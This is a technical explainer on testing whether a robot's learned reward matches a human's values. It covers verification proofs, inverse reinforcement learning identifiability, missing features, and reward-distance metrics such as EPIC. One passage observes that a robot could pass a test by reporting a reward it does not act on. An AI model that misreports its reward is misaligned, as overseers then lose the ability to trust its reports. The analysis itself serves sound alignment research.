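Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment can be insufficient. If a second environment allows a difference in feature totals between two trajectories that no combination of such differences from the first can produce, some wrong reward fits all the feedback from the first and fails in the second. For example, on a table where no route passes over the laptop, nothing the robot does depends on its laptop weight. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the bold robot passes on the usual table, where the routes differ in both features, and still fails elsewhere.

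### Two environments that cover all the others

Theorem 2 of *Value Alignment Verification* makes the much stronger claim that two specially built environments are enough to verify ε-alignment in every environment with the same states and human reward. The actions, transition probabilities and starting states can differ, and the reward need not be linear in any features.

The test compares rewards on a common scale from 0 to 1:

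$$[R](s) = \frac{R(s) - \min R}{\max R - \min R}.$$

The formula printed in the paper subtracts the maximum instead, which gives values from −1 to 0. That doesn't fit the proof, which subtracts the minimum and later uses the values to set probabilities. The scale comes from Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which subtracts the minimum. On this scale, the island's rewards of 50 for green, −1 for white and −50 for blue become 1, 0.49 and 0.

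Lemma 2 says how close the two normalised rewards have to be. If

$$\left|[R](s) - [R'](s)\right| \le \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{2} \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

then a rational robot with reward $R'$ is ε-aligned in all these environments. To see why, call the right-hand side $\tau$. The discounts for all steps add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so switching from one reward to the other changes the value of any policy by at most $\tau/(1-\gamma) = \varepsilon/2$. By the robot's reward, the human's best policy therefore looks at most ε/2 worse than it is, and the robot's own policy looks at most ε/2 better. Since the robot's policy is at least as good by its own reward, the true gap between the two is at most ε.

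With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the tolerance is 0.05. This ε is on the normalised scale, where no policy can be worth more than 10. On the island, where rewards span 100 points, it corresponds to a regret of 100 in the human's units.

### Stay or gamble

The tester can check the tolerance without seeing the robot's reward. She builds environments in which the robot can never leave the states that are best and worst for the human once it enters them. In every other state $s$, the robot can either stay or gamble. Gambling takes it to the best state with probability $\alpha_s$ and to the worst state otherwise.

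On the normalised scale, staying forever in $s$ is worth $[R](s)/(1-\gamma)$ to the human, and gambling is worth

$$[R](s) + \frac{\gamma\,\alpha_s}{1-\gamma}.$$

Staying is better exactly when $[R](s) > \alpha_s$. The tester sets $\alpha_s$ to $[R](s)$ minus the tolerance in the first environment and to $[R](s)$ plus the tolerance in the second, but never below 0 or above 1. The human's values for a state with a normalised reward of 0.6 are as follows.

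| | Chance of the best state | Stay | Gamble | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First environment | 0.55 | 6.00 | 5.55 | stay |
| Second environment | 0.65 | 6.00 | 6.45 | gamble |

A robot that gives both right answers has a normalised reward between 0.55 and 0.65 for this state, which is within 0.05 of the human's. If its reward were 0.7, staying would be worth 7 to it and the second gamble 6.55, so it would stay and fail the test.

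This reasoning assumes that the robot agrees with the human about which states are best and worst, and the robot's answers show this too. The second environment differs from the first only in offering a better chance of the human's best state. If this makes the robot switch from staying to gambling, it can't value that state less than the human's worst state. Its two answers also show that its reward for every other state lies between its rewards for these two, so they are the robot's best and worst states as well.

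### What the two queries leave out

Each of the two "queries" asks for a complete policy, so the number of answers grows with the size of the map, even though one observed action per state is enough for a rational robot. With 100 states, the robot has to choose an action in 98 of them in each environment, which makes 196 answers. With 10,000 states, it gives 19,996. The two-question island test avoided this growth by assuming a linear reward over three colours, whereas in Theorem 2 the reward of every state can vary separately.

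The tester must also know the human's reward for every state and be able to build any environment. For the coffee robot, she would need a machine that moves a cup from above the laptop straight into the owner's hand 65% of the time. A simulator could do this, but the result would apply to the real table only if the robot used the same reward function in both.

"All environments" means all environments with the same states as the test. A kitchen with an aquarium on the table has states that the test never included, so a robot that passes could assign them any reward.

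The theorem also allows the discount factor to vary, but the tolerance in Lemma 2 depends on it. A robot that passes with a tolerance of 0.05 has a regret of at most 1 when $\gamma = 0.9$. When $\gamma = 0.99$, the same tolerance only guarantees that regret is at most 10. The tester has to fix the largest discount factor in advance, because the required tolerance shrinks towards zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

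Robots with the same reward in every state are another exception. The proof divides by the difference between the robot's highest and lowest rewards, which is zero for such a robot. Like the robot with the all-zero reward, it may give all the right answers by luck and then do anything in the next environment. Amin and Singh explicitly exclude constant rewards from their own result.

According to the theorem, the test determines ε-alignment, but the proof shows only that robots which pass are aligned. Some aligned robots fail. For example, suppose a robot's normalised reward matches the human's everywhere except in one state, where it is 0.66 instead of 0.6. The robot stays in that state in the second environment, so it fails. But with a discount of 0.9, an error of 0.06 in one state adds up to at most 0.6, so the robot's regret is below 1 in every environment.

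### Learning the reward with the same queries

Amin and Singh used such gambles to learn a reward that nobody knows in advance. With $d$ states and a precision of ε on the normalised scale, their algorithm needs

$$O\left(\log \frac{d}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

environments, and it observes a complete policy in each.

1. It finds the best state by elimination. It pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state or move to the other one in the pair. Each environment halves the number of candidates. The same procedure finds the worst state.
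2. It offers the gamble in every other state and runs a binary search on the probability. If the agent stays, the next environment offers better odds, and if the agent gambles, the next one offers worse odds. All states share the same environments, so the number of rounds depends only on the precision.

For 100 states and a precision of 0.05, this takes at most 18 environments: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and four for the binary search. For 10,000 states it takes at most 32. The tester needs only two because she already knows what the reward should be and can check just below and just above it. The saving is modest because the number of environments needed to find the reward grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

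Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic for a learner to control an environment completely, so they also study experimenters with limited choices, such as someone who can only put up walls in a maze. Suppose that in one maze an agent always takes the shortest path to square $x$. It may care only about $x$, or it may also like square $y$ a little. The experimenter can test this by arranging the walls so that $x$ is 11 steps away and $y$ only four. If the agent now goes to $y$, the experimenter learns that $y$ is rewarding and roughly how its reward compares with that of $x$.

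In their simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best of many attempts to infer these rewards from a single maze was still wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. Their algorithm chooses further mazes greedily, each time picking the one guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions.

Someone who cannot choose the tasks at all is worse off. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an adversary picks each task and can force any learning algorithm to make a number of mistakes at least proportional to $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of unknown reward values. Here $d$ multiplies the logarithm, while in Amin and Singh's bound it appears only inside the logarithm.

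### How much do ordinary environments reveal?

Two environments can also be enough to identify a reward even if nobody designed them for this purpose, as long as the agent's choices are slightly random. Identifiability theory usually assumes an entropy-regularised expert, who earns a bonus for varying her actions. She chooses better actions more often, and the frequencies show how much better they are.

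Suppose each robot chooses a route with probability proportional to $e^{V}$, where $V$ is the route's value. On the usual table, a robot with the owner's weights would then take the detour about 97% of the time and a bold robot of this kind about 52%, so a few dozen trials would distinguish them. If both robots were strictly rational, the trials would not distinguish them, because the detour has the highest value for each and both would always take it.

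Even exact frequencies from one environment leave a lot open. For any choice of a number $v(s)$ for each state, the reward

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

explains the observed policy $\pi$ perfectly, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus for variety. These free numbers are the same kind of freedom as in potential shaping. But they enter through the transition probabilities, so a second environment with different transitions can rule out most of the choices. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proved that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to an added constant. Two different discount factors in the same environment can be enough too.

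*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a form of the condition that a computer can check. Two environments with $|S|$ states have $2|S|$ free numbers in total, and requiring their reward formulas to agree for every state and action gives a system of linear equations. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of that system has rank $2|S| - 1$, leaving one degree of freedom. Two environments on a 100-state grid that differed only in how often a move went astray (40% or 20% of the time) met the condition.

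Some rewards cannot be identified however many environments the learner sees. Rolland and colleagues prove this for tasks with an exogenous variable, one that changes regardless of what the agent does. Suppose the coffee robot's reward includes a bonus for a hot room. If the robot cannot affect the temperature, it gets the same bonus whatever it does, so the bonus cannot be inferred from its behaviour. The bonus can do harm only once the robot moves to a house where it can operate the thermostat.

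A tester who cares about only one new environment does not need to identify the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues show that any reward compatible with the observed experts leads to optimal behaviour in the new environment exactly when watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. In a grid with random wind, the reward was never identifiable, but observing experts under four different wind distributions was enough to train an optimal policy for any other wind distribution. A tester could use this criterion to decide which environments she can safely leave out, at least for robots whose action probabilities she knows.

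### Choosing which environments to observe

With a limited number of demonstrations, the choice of environments matters. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm for choosing from a fixed set. It first goes through each environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. For linear rewards and entropy-regularised experts, they prove that the learner's regret in any new environment has an upper bound with two terms. One shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from directions in the reward that none of the available environments reveals, and more demonstrations do not reduce it. For example, if none of the available tables has a laptop on it, more demonstrations on those tables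 will not show how the reward depends on laptops.

Researchers compared several methods on randomly generated tasks with ten training environments that differed to varying degrees. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst regret across 1,000 unseen environments.

| How the learner chose environments | Worst regret |
|---|---|
| Most informative, from the start | 0.13 |
| Most informative, after going through them in turn | 0.14 |
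| Where the current estimate should do worst | 0.17 |
| Each in turn | 0.20 |
| One environment throughout | 0.24 |

The guarantee applies to the version that starts by going through the environments in turn, and only if this phase is long enough. The required length depends on the unknown reward, so Villin and colleagues used a third of the demonstrations for it. The version that skips this phase did best but has no guarantee.

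In a second experiment, with 100 mazes, the version that skipped the phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as going through the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes where the expert could not reach any goal. An entropy-regularised expert in such a maze wanders evenly in all directions, which shows that it values all the reachable squares equally.

The method in the third row of the table comes from *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). That paper also describes earlier work by He and Dragan that is closer to a test. A person writes a first version of the reward function, and the computer searches for an unusual environment where the function fails, so that she can correct it. Any failure it finds is a real error, but the reward function may still not match her values even if the search finds none.

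All these methods need data about the states that will matter in the new environment, and a single expert may never visit some of them. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) combines data from many agents with different rewards in the same environment, so one agent can miss a state as long as others visit it. This works if the agents' rewards are mixtures of a few shared components. In the paper's experiments, the learned rewards led to lower regret in new environments than rewards learned by the comparison methods.

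## What breaks when the set of possible reward functions grows?

The exact tests assume that the tester has listed every feature that matters, and that the human's and the robot's rewards are both weighted sums of those features. Moving the furniture does not change the list. Adding known features to it makes an exact test longer, but the test is still a proof. The test can give the wrong result if the tester omits a feature that matters or if the rewards are not weighted sums. It can also fail if the robot plans badly or misreports its reward, or if the tester mistakes the human's errors for preferences.

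### Why more features need more questions

Suppose a delivery robot loses one point per step, plus a penalty for crossing each of the building's ten floor materials, with no discounting. The human would take a detour of two extra steps to avoid gravel, but not a detour of five, so an aligned robot's penalty for gravel must lie between 2 and 5 points. These comparisons don't constrain the penalty for sand or any other material, so bounding all ten penalties this way takes twenty questions.

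A route that crosses both gravel and sand adds another condition. If the human would cross both to avoid eight extra steps, the two penalties must add up to less than 8. A robot with a penalty of 4.5 for each material answers every single-material question correctly but takes the detour, because its penalties add up to 9. Ten materials form 45 pairs, which could add 45 questions and bring the complete test to 65. Routes across three materials could add more.

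If the robot can report its reward for single cells, the tester can calculate every trade-off from eleven answers, one for each material and one for plain floor. Testing with preference questions takes more answers because each one shows only which side of one boundary the weights are on.

With a heuristic test, more features also make a pass less convincing. If alignment requires meeting ten independent conditions, and half of all randomly drawn robots meet each one, only one robot in 1,024 is aligned. A test that passes every aligned robot and 1% of the misaligned ones would pass about ten misaligned robots for every aligned one.

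Learning the human's weights becomes harder too. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gave each of three features a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, which produced 19 different reward functions after rescaling. Ten features with the same possible weights would produce 58,025.

### A carpet that the test leaves out

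In the earlier two-route task, the human wants the robot to cross two white cells instead of one blue cell. A tester who thinks that only white, blue and the goal matter asks the robot for its reward in the first white cell, the blue cell and the goal. She infers the weights $(-2, -10, 20)$ from the answers. These weights give the long route an advantage of 3.96, so the robot passes the test.

But the second white cell has a carpet, and the robot also gives carpet a weight of −5. The robot would reach that cell at step 2, so the carpet subtracts $0.81 \times 5 = 4.05$ from the value of the long route. The total becomes −0.09 and the robot crosses the blue cell, a loss of 39.24 for the human. The robot is rational and all its answers were true. The tester went wrong by assuming that both white cells had the same reward.

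One more question, about the second white cell, would have exposed the problem. The robot's reward there is −7, but weights for only white, blue and the goal must give both white cells the same reward. The contradiction proves that the list of features is incomplete, though it doesn't identify the missing one. The shortest test cannot produce a contradiction, because it asks exactly as many questions as there are unknown weights. A tester who doubts her list should therefore ask about extra cells whose answers she thinks she can predict. If an unlisted feature affects 2% of cells, she must ask about 149 random cells for a 95% chance that at least one is affected.

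Asking the robot to choose between the two complete routes would also have caught the error, because its choice depends on everything along them that affects its reward. But on a larger map, the carpet might lie on a route the tester never asks about.

She can also insist on a safety margin. Suppose unlisted features change the robot's reward by at most $\eta$ in any cell. On this map, they can change the comparison by at most

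$$(0.9 + 0.81 + 0.9 + 0.081)\,\eta = 2.691\,\eta,$$

where the terms come from the first white cell, the second white cell, the blue cell and the goal. A pass at 3.96 is therefore safe for $\eta$ below 1.47. For an arbitrary map, each inequality of the exact test needs a margin of more than $2\gamma\eta/(1-\gamma)$, or $18\eta$ when $\gamma = 0.9$. But to use either formula, the tester has to put a limit on the importance of features she hasn't thought of.

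The missing feature can also be part of the human's reward. Suppose she gives carpet a weight of −60, but the tester's record of her values leaves it out. The carpet subtracts 48.6 from the long route's advantage of 39.24, so she prefers the short route by 9.36. A robot without her dislike of carpet passes the test and takes the wrong route. Asking the robot more questions cannot reveal this mistake, because the error is in the tester's record of her values.

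### Rewards that are not weighted sums

Panigrahi and Patnaik concluded from their replication that the gridworld tests also work with non-linear rewards. This is less reassuring if every cell has exactly one of $k$ colours, because even a non-linear function of the colours then takes at most $k$ values, and $k$ weights can reproduce it exactly. Non-linearity causes trouble when several features occur together and the effect of one on the reward depends on the others.

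For example, a laptop owner might mind an open cup of coffee above her laptop, but not an open cup elsewhere or a closed cup above the laptop. Her reward is −5 for the combination and 0 for either feature alone. A tester who assumes the reward is a weighted sum asks the robot about each feature separately, gets 0 both times, and predicts 0 for the combination. A robot that has learned her reward and one that ignores the laptop give the same two answers, so the tester cannot tell them apart.

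Brown and colleagues respond to the worry about linearity by pointing out that the features may themselves be learned, so a weighted sum of them can represent a complicated reward. For example, if the tester adds a feature that is 1 only for an open cup above the laptop, the owner's reward is linear again and the proof applies. But ten yes-or-no features have 45 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations of values, so a list that covers every interaction can be very long.

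Learning the features keeps their number small but makes it harder to know what they represent. The proof requires the same features to describe both the human's reward and the robot's. Features taken from the robot may miss something the human cares about. If they don't distinguish open cups from closed ones, for example, no choice of weights will reproduce the reward of an owner who cares about the difference. Features taken from a model of the human's choices may miss something the robot's reward depends on, such as the carpet. A tester who relies on learned features therefore has to check them as well as the weights.

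### Robots that plan badly or misreport their rewards

A robot can have acceptable weights and still choose the wrong route because it doesn't plan far enough ahead. Suppose the robot with weights $(-2, -10, 20)$ plans only two steps ahead, and this time there is no carpet. The first two steps of the short route reach the blue cell and the goal, worth $-9 + 16.2 = 7.2$. The first two steps of the long route reach two white cells but not the goal, worth $-3.42$. The robot takes the short route, although its weights pass the exact test.

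Random errors have a different effect. Suppose the robot chooses between the routes with probabilities proportional to $e^V$, where $V$ is a route's value by the robot's own reward. With weights $(-2, -10, 20)$, it takes the wrong route 1.9% of the time, and the human's average loss is 0.73. Dividing all the weights by ten doesn't change which route is best, and the robot still passes the exact test. But the two routes are now so close in value that it takes the wrong one 40% of the time, and the average loss rises to 15.8.

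The scale of the weights therefore matters for a robot that makes random errors. A tester who knows how the errors depend on value can allow for this. To keep the average loss below 1 in this task, she should require an advantage of at least 3.65 for the long route instead of accepting any positive advantage.

If the robot's answers don't come from the reward it acts on, the test proves only that the reported reward is aligned. For example, the hasty robot with weights $(-1, -2, 50)$ would pass if it reported $(-2, -10, 20)$. Seeing it take the short route once would disprove that report if the robot plans perfectly, but seeing a robot take the long route would not confirm its report, because many different weights lead to that choice.

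### Why behaviour cannot separate values from mistakes

The tester faces a similar problem when she infers the human's values. Suppose a person always carries her coffee over the laptop, although she could take a detour or not deliver it at all. Each of these explanations predicts her behaviour perfectly:

| Her weights for delivery and the laptop | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| $(10, 0)$ | She takes the best route |
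| $(10, -5)$ | She never notices the laptop but otherwise plans well |
| $(-10, 0)$ | She always does what is worst by her own values |
| $(0, 0)$ | She follows a habit |

A robot that adopts the weights in the first row will carry the cup over the laptop. If the second row is correct, she would have wanted the detour. More observations of the same kind cannot show which explanation is correct, because all four predict the same choices.

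*Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proved that this problem is general. It models a person as a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns rewards into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. Without restrictions on the planner, observing a person's behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

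Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. One possible explanation pairs a perfectly rational planner with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person actually does. Describing this pair takes little more than describing her behaviour. Any other complete explanation must also contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so it can be at most slightly simpler. A realistic account of her, including her biases, is probably more complicated. A preference for simplicity could therefore favour the view that everything she does is what she wants.

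Inferring a person's reward function requires an assumption about how people choose, but it doesn't have to be exactly right. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows which errors are harmless. Suppose a learner assumes the usual model, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. With unlimited data and a known environment, the learner still finds a reward with the right optimal policies if, in every state, the actions the person takes most often are exactly the best ones by her own reward.

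In the coffee task, the owner's detour is worth 3.69 more to her than the short route, so the model with $\beta = 1$ predicts she takes it about 98% of the time. If she takes it only 60% of the time, the learner infers an advantage of 0.41, which is much too small but still favours the detour. If she is distracted and takes it 40% of the time, the learner infers that she prefers the short route by 0.41, and the robot copies her mistake by taking the short route.

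Errors about how much a person discounts the future can be more harmful. Suppose a person's reward function might include a gain of 5 for entering a room and a loss of 10 for leaving it one step later. If her discount factor is 0.5, the two cancel, since $5 - 0.5 \times 10 = 0$. She behaves the same way whether or not her reward includes them, so no amount of her behaviour would show a robot whether to include them. But if the robot plans with a discount factor of 0.9, they add up to −4 and could change which route is best.

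In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate conclude that even very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. A learner can therefore be wrong about how often a person makes mistakes and still get her optimal policies right, but it can tolerate less error about what she is trying to plan for.

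### Detecting that no available reward explains the human

A robot with an incomplete list of features will normally pick the best of the wrong reward functions. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues wanted the robot to notice when none of them fits. In their model, the probability of a demonstration $\mathbf{x}$ is

$$P(\mathbf{x} \mid \theta, \beta) \propto e^{-\beta\, \theta \cdot \Phi(\mathbf{x})},$$

where $\Phi(\mathbf{x})$ contains the feature totals and $\theta$ contains the weights, written as costs. Researchers usually fix $\beta$, the person's reliability. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with $\theta$. If some weights explain the demonstrations well, they get a high probability together with a high $\beta$. If no weights do, the posterior favours a low $\beta$ for all of them, which means that the person's choices look random.

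Suppose the robot knows only about speed and the laptop. The owner wants to keep the hot coffee away from her lap, so she takes the slowest of three routes, which also passes closest to the laptop. This is the worst route however she weighs speed against the laptop. Someone who cared only about these two features would rarely take it, but someone choosing at random would take it a third of the time. Her demonstration therefore favours a low $\beta$ under every set of weights the robot considers.

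Even when the weights have a fixed length, the same value of $\beta$ can mean different things in different settings, so Bobu and colleagues recommend using a few simulated demonstrations to decide what counts as low.

In a test of the method, 12 people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee. The robot's three features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop.

| What participants tried to do | Was the feature on the robot's list? | What the robot inferred |
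|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with high confidence, from 10 of the 12 single demonstrations |
| Keep away from the person's body | No | Low confidence in every set of weights |
| Keep away from the body, from a different starting position | No | High confidence that the laptop mattered, if the path also avoided it |
| Keep close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, the right weights from all 12 |

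The third case is the dangerous one for a tester because nothing signals to the robot that a feature is missing. The people wanted the robot to avoid their bodies, but a listed feature, distance from the laptop, explained some of their movements. The learned reward would be wrong wherever avoiding the laptop didn't also mean avoiding the person. Demonstrations that ignored the laptop did produce low confidence, so a more varied set can help.

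The fourth case shows that low confidence doesn't always mean a feature is missing. Lowering the cup immediately was the best way to stay close to the table by the robot's measure, so most people's gradual lowering looked like error. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose.

### When a person corrects the robot

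The robot can also look for missing features when someone pushes its arm to correct it. It compares the actual push $u_H$ with the weakest push $u^*$ that would have changed the listed features in the same way:

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u_H \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, and $\lambda$ sets how much the person wants to avoid effort. With $k = 7$ and $\lambda = 1$, if she pushes with a strength of 5 when 4.9 would have been enough, $\hat{\beta}$ is about 3.5. If 3 would have been enough, $\hat{\beta}$ is about 0.2. In the second case, she was probably trying to change something else, such as the cup's angle, and moved the cup closer to the table by accident.

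The robot uses earlier pushes with known purposes to estimate how likely each value of $\hat{\beta}$ is when a listed feature explains the push and when none does. It then learns less from pushes that the listed features probably don't explain.

Twelve other people tried this method and one that always learned from their corrections. They corrected the cup's height in two tasks and its angle in two others. The robot's list of features included the corrected feature in only one task of each pair. In the two tasks where the list included the feature, the methods did about equally well ($p = 0.9991$). In the other two, the new method brought the robot's path significantly closer to the intended one than the other method did ($p = 0.001$). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method. The analysis relied on repeated trials by the same 12 people, so these $p$-values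 may make the evidence look stronger than it is.

This method prevents the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but a robot without the cup's angle on its list still doesn't learn to keep the cup upright. Ratings of how well the robot completed or understood the task did not improve significantly.

### Why a longer list makes detection harder

With more features, a robot can find an explanation for almost anything. Suppose someone answers preference questions by tossing a coin. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the probability that some set of $k$ weights agrees with all $n$ answers, as long as the questions are sufficiently different from one another:

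$$\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{n-1}{i}.$$

| Coin-toss answers | Three features | Ten features |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.04% | 50% |
| 40 | almost 0 | 0.05% |

Twenty answers are enough to show that three features don't explain them, but ten features have an even chance of perfectly fitting twenty answers chosen by coin toss. A missing feature can be even harder to detect when the answers reflect real preferences, because those usually depend partly on the listed features too.

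Adding every feature the tester can think of makes it less likely that an important one is missing, but the tester then needs more human answers to notice if one still is. Bobu and colleagues likewise warn that when the robot has a rich set of possible rewards, a single demonstration cannot reveal a missing feature, and the robot will need many varied demonstrations.

### Asking for the missing feature

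When a robot detects that its features don't explain a correction, it can ask for more demonstrations of the whole task. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot instead asks about the missing feature. The person guides the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, she would start with the cup above the laptop and move the cup away.

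*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) calls these movements feature traces. The feature changes in one direction along a trace, so a trace with 50 positions implies 1,225 pairwise comparisons. A demonstration of the whole task would mix the laptop's influence with everything else the person cares about.

The robot learns the new feature from raw measurements of the scene and adds it to its reward. In experiments with a real robot arm and a user study in simulation, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues' method needed less data than one that learned the entire reward from demonstrations, and its reward worked better in new situations. The 2022 paper extends the method to demonstrations collected in advance. The person first teaches each feature separately, then shows how they combine.

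Adding a missing feature to the list invalidates earlier test results. Once the tester in the two-route task adds carpet to the list of features, the comparison of the routes has four numbers, $(1.71, -0.9, -0.081, 0.81)$, and the robot that passed at 3.96 now fails at −0.09. Learned features also need their own checks, because a feature learned from traces around one laptop may not respond correctly to another.

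More recent methods use language to decide which features matter. Merker and colleagues' robot tries to find out which of its candidate features a person has neglected by considering every possible combination, which means 1,024 combinations for ten features. A language model narrows these down by estimating which features people are likely to care about. If the model rates the laptop as irrelevant, the robot is unlikely to ask about it.

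*Masked IRL* trains one reward model that takes instructions as input, instead of a separate model for each preference. This requires less training data, but the tester has to check a different reward for each instruction, and a pass on one instruction doesn't show that the reward is right for another.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) argues that specifying all relevant features before deployment is often unrealistic in homes and other changing environments. Its method adds features through spoken or written corrections and learns their weights from demonstrations. A correction can add a feature that no demonstration has shown, such as the need to keep coffee away from an aquarium. But someone has to think of the correction, and any test the robot passed beforehand covers only the features it had then.

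### Can a detector find a feature that nobody has revealed?

Suppose two people have given a robot the same demonstrations, corrections and answers. One would mind if the robot carried coffee over an aquarium and the other wouldn't, but neither has had an aquarium on their table. Whatever its algorithm, a detector that relies on human input must treat them alike, because it receives the same data from both. It will either miss the first person's concern or raise a false alarm for the second.

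Merker and colleagues' method has the same limit, because it finds neglected features by how much they vary across demonstrations. If an aquarium is always at the far end of the room, the distance to it may hardly vary, whether or not the person cares about the aquarium. The method then has to rely on the language model's general knowledge of what people care about to raise any question about it.

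Human input can at least help a tester put an upper bound on how often unexplained preferences occur. If a person has responded in 59 randomly chosen situations and her features explained every response, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such situations would produce an unexplained response. This assumes that the detector recognises unexplained responses and that the robot will face the same mix of situations in use. The bound does not measure how much harm a rare mistake would do.

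A robot could avoid relying on past input by asking about every unfamiliar object it sees. It would then ask about the aquarium, but also about every new vase and fruit bowl.

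## How are reward functions learned by neural networks checked?

Many robots now get their rewards from a neural network that takes in a video and an instruction and returns a score. The exact test can't be used on such a network because it requires the human's reward and the robot's to use the same features. A network that scores a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels takes in 12,288 numbers, and its weights don't correspond to anything the coffee's owner could name. A tester could treat the values in the network's last layer as features, but nobody knows what weights the owner would give them. The test also needs a list of states and their transition probabilities, which a tester doesn't have for camera images.

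With a linear reward, a few answers determine many others because the same weights apply everywhere. A flexible enough neural network can score every video in a test correctly and still give any score to a video that looks different, so asking more questions doesn't rule out errors on such videos. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient works for networks too, but it covers only trajectories that someone has ranked.

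An older check is to train a robot on the learned reward and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a tester may blame a correct reward when the training fails, or accept a wrong one because the robot behaves well. The bold coffee robot, for example, had a wrong reward but behaved well until books blocked the usual detour.

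### Comparing two rewards without training a robot

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance between reward functions called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). The first step removes potential shaping, which changes the rewards but not the best policy. It replaces each reward $R(s,a,s')$ with

$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar{m},$$

where $m(x)$ is the average reward for taking a random action in state $x$ and ending up in a random state, drawn independently of $x$ and the action, and $\bar{m}$ is the average of $m$ over the states. Shaping that adds to the reward for entering a state also takes away from the reward for leaving it, and the averages cancel both changes.

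Suppose a robot moves between a table and a counter and gets 1 point for every move that ends at the counter. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, and a designer adds shaping with a potential of 10 for the counter and 0 for the table.

| Move | Original reward | With shaping | Both after the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table to table | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Table to counter | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Counter to table | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
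| Counter to counter | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves and converts it to a distance from 0 to 1:

$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so the distance between a reward and its rescaled version is zero. The two rewards in the example also have a distance of zero. Without the first step, their correlation would be 0.71 and their distance 0.38.

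Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on regret. If a robot follows the best policy for $R_2$, its regret under $R_1$ is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_1 \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_1, R_2).$$

Here $\lVert R_1 \rVert_2$ measures the typical size of the rewards, and $K$ is large if some moves are much more common under the best policies than in the sample. The limit shrinks to zero with the distance and holds even for environments with new transition probabilities, but it is loose. If every reward is 1 or −1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, regret cannot exceed 20. A distance of 0.1 gives a limit of 16 in the most favourable case, $K = 1$. With uniform sampling over 100 states and four actions, $K$ can reach 40,000, which gives a limit of 640,000. In practice, EPIC is more useful for comparing learned rewards with one another, and Gleave and colleagues report that it predicted how well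 policies trained on those rewards performed.

### Why the sample of moves matters

EPIC gives little weight to errors on moves that are rare in the sample. If a reward depends only on where a move ends, EPIC's first step subtracts a constant, so the distance can be calculated from the correlation alone. Suppose the coffee's owner assigns 10 to a move that delivers the coffee, −5 to one that ends above the laptop and 0 to all others. Suppose also that a tenth of the sampled moves deliver the coffee.

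| Share of sampled moves that end above the laptop | Distance of a robot that ignores the laptop, $(10, 0)$ | Distance of the cautious robot, $(10, -20)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

If the sample used to compute EPIC, a distance between reward functions, leaves out the laptop, a robot that would carry coffee over the laptop can get a perfect result. The cautious robot is exactly aligned on the usual table, yet its reward function is farther from the owner's than that of the robot that takes the wrong route. EPIC is meant to cover other environments too, including those where the cautious robot refuses to deliver, so it can't settle which robot is aligned on a particular table.

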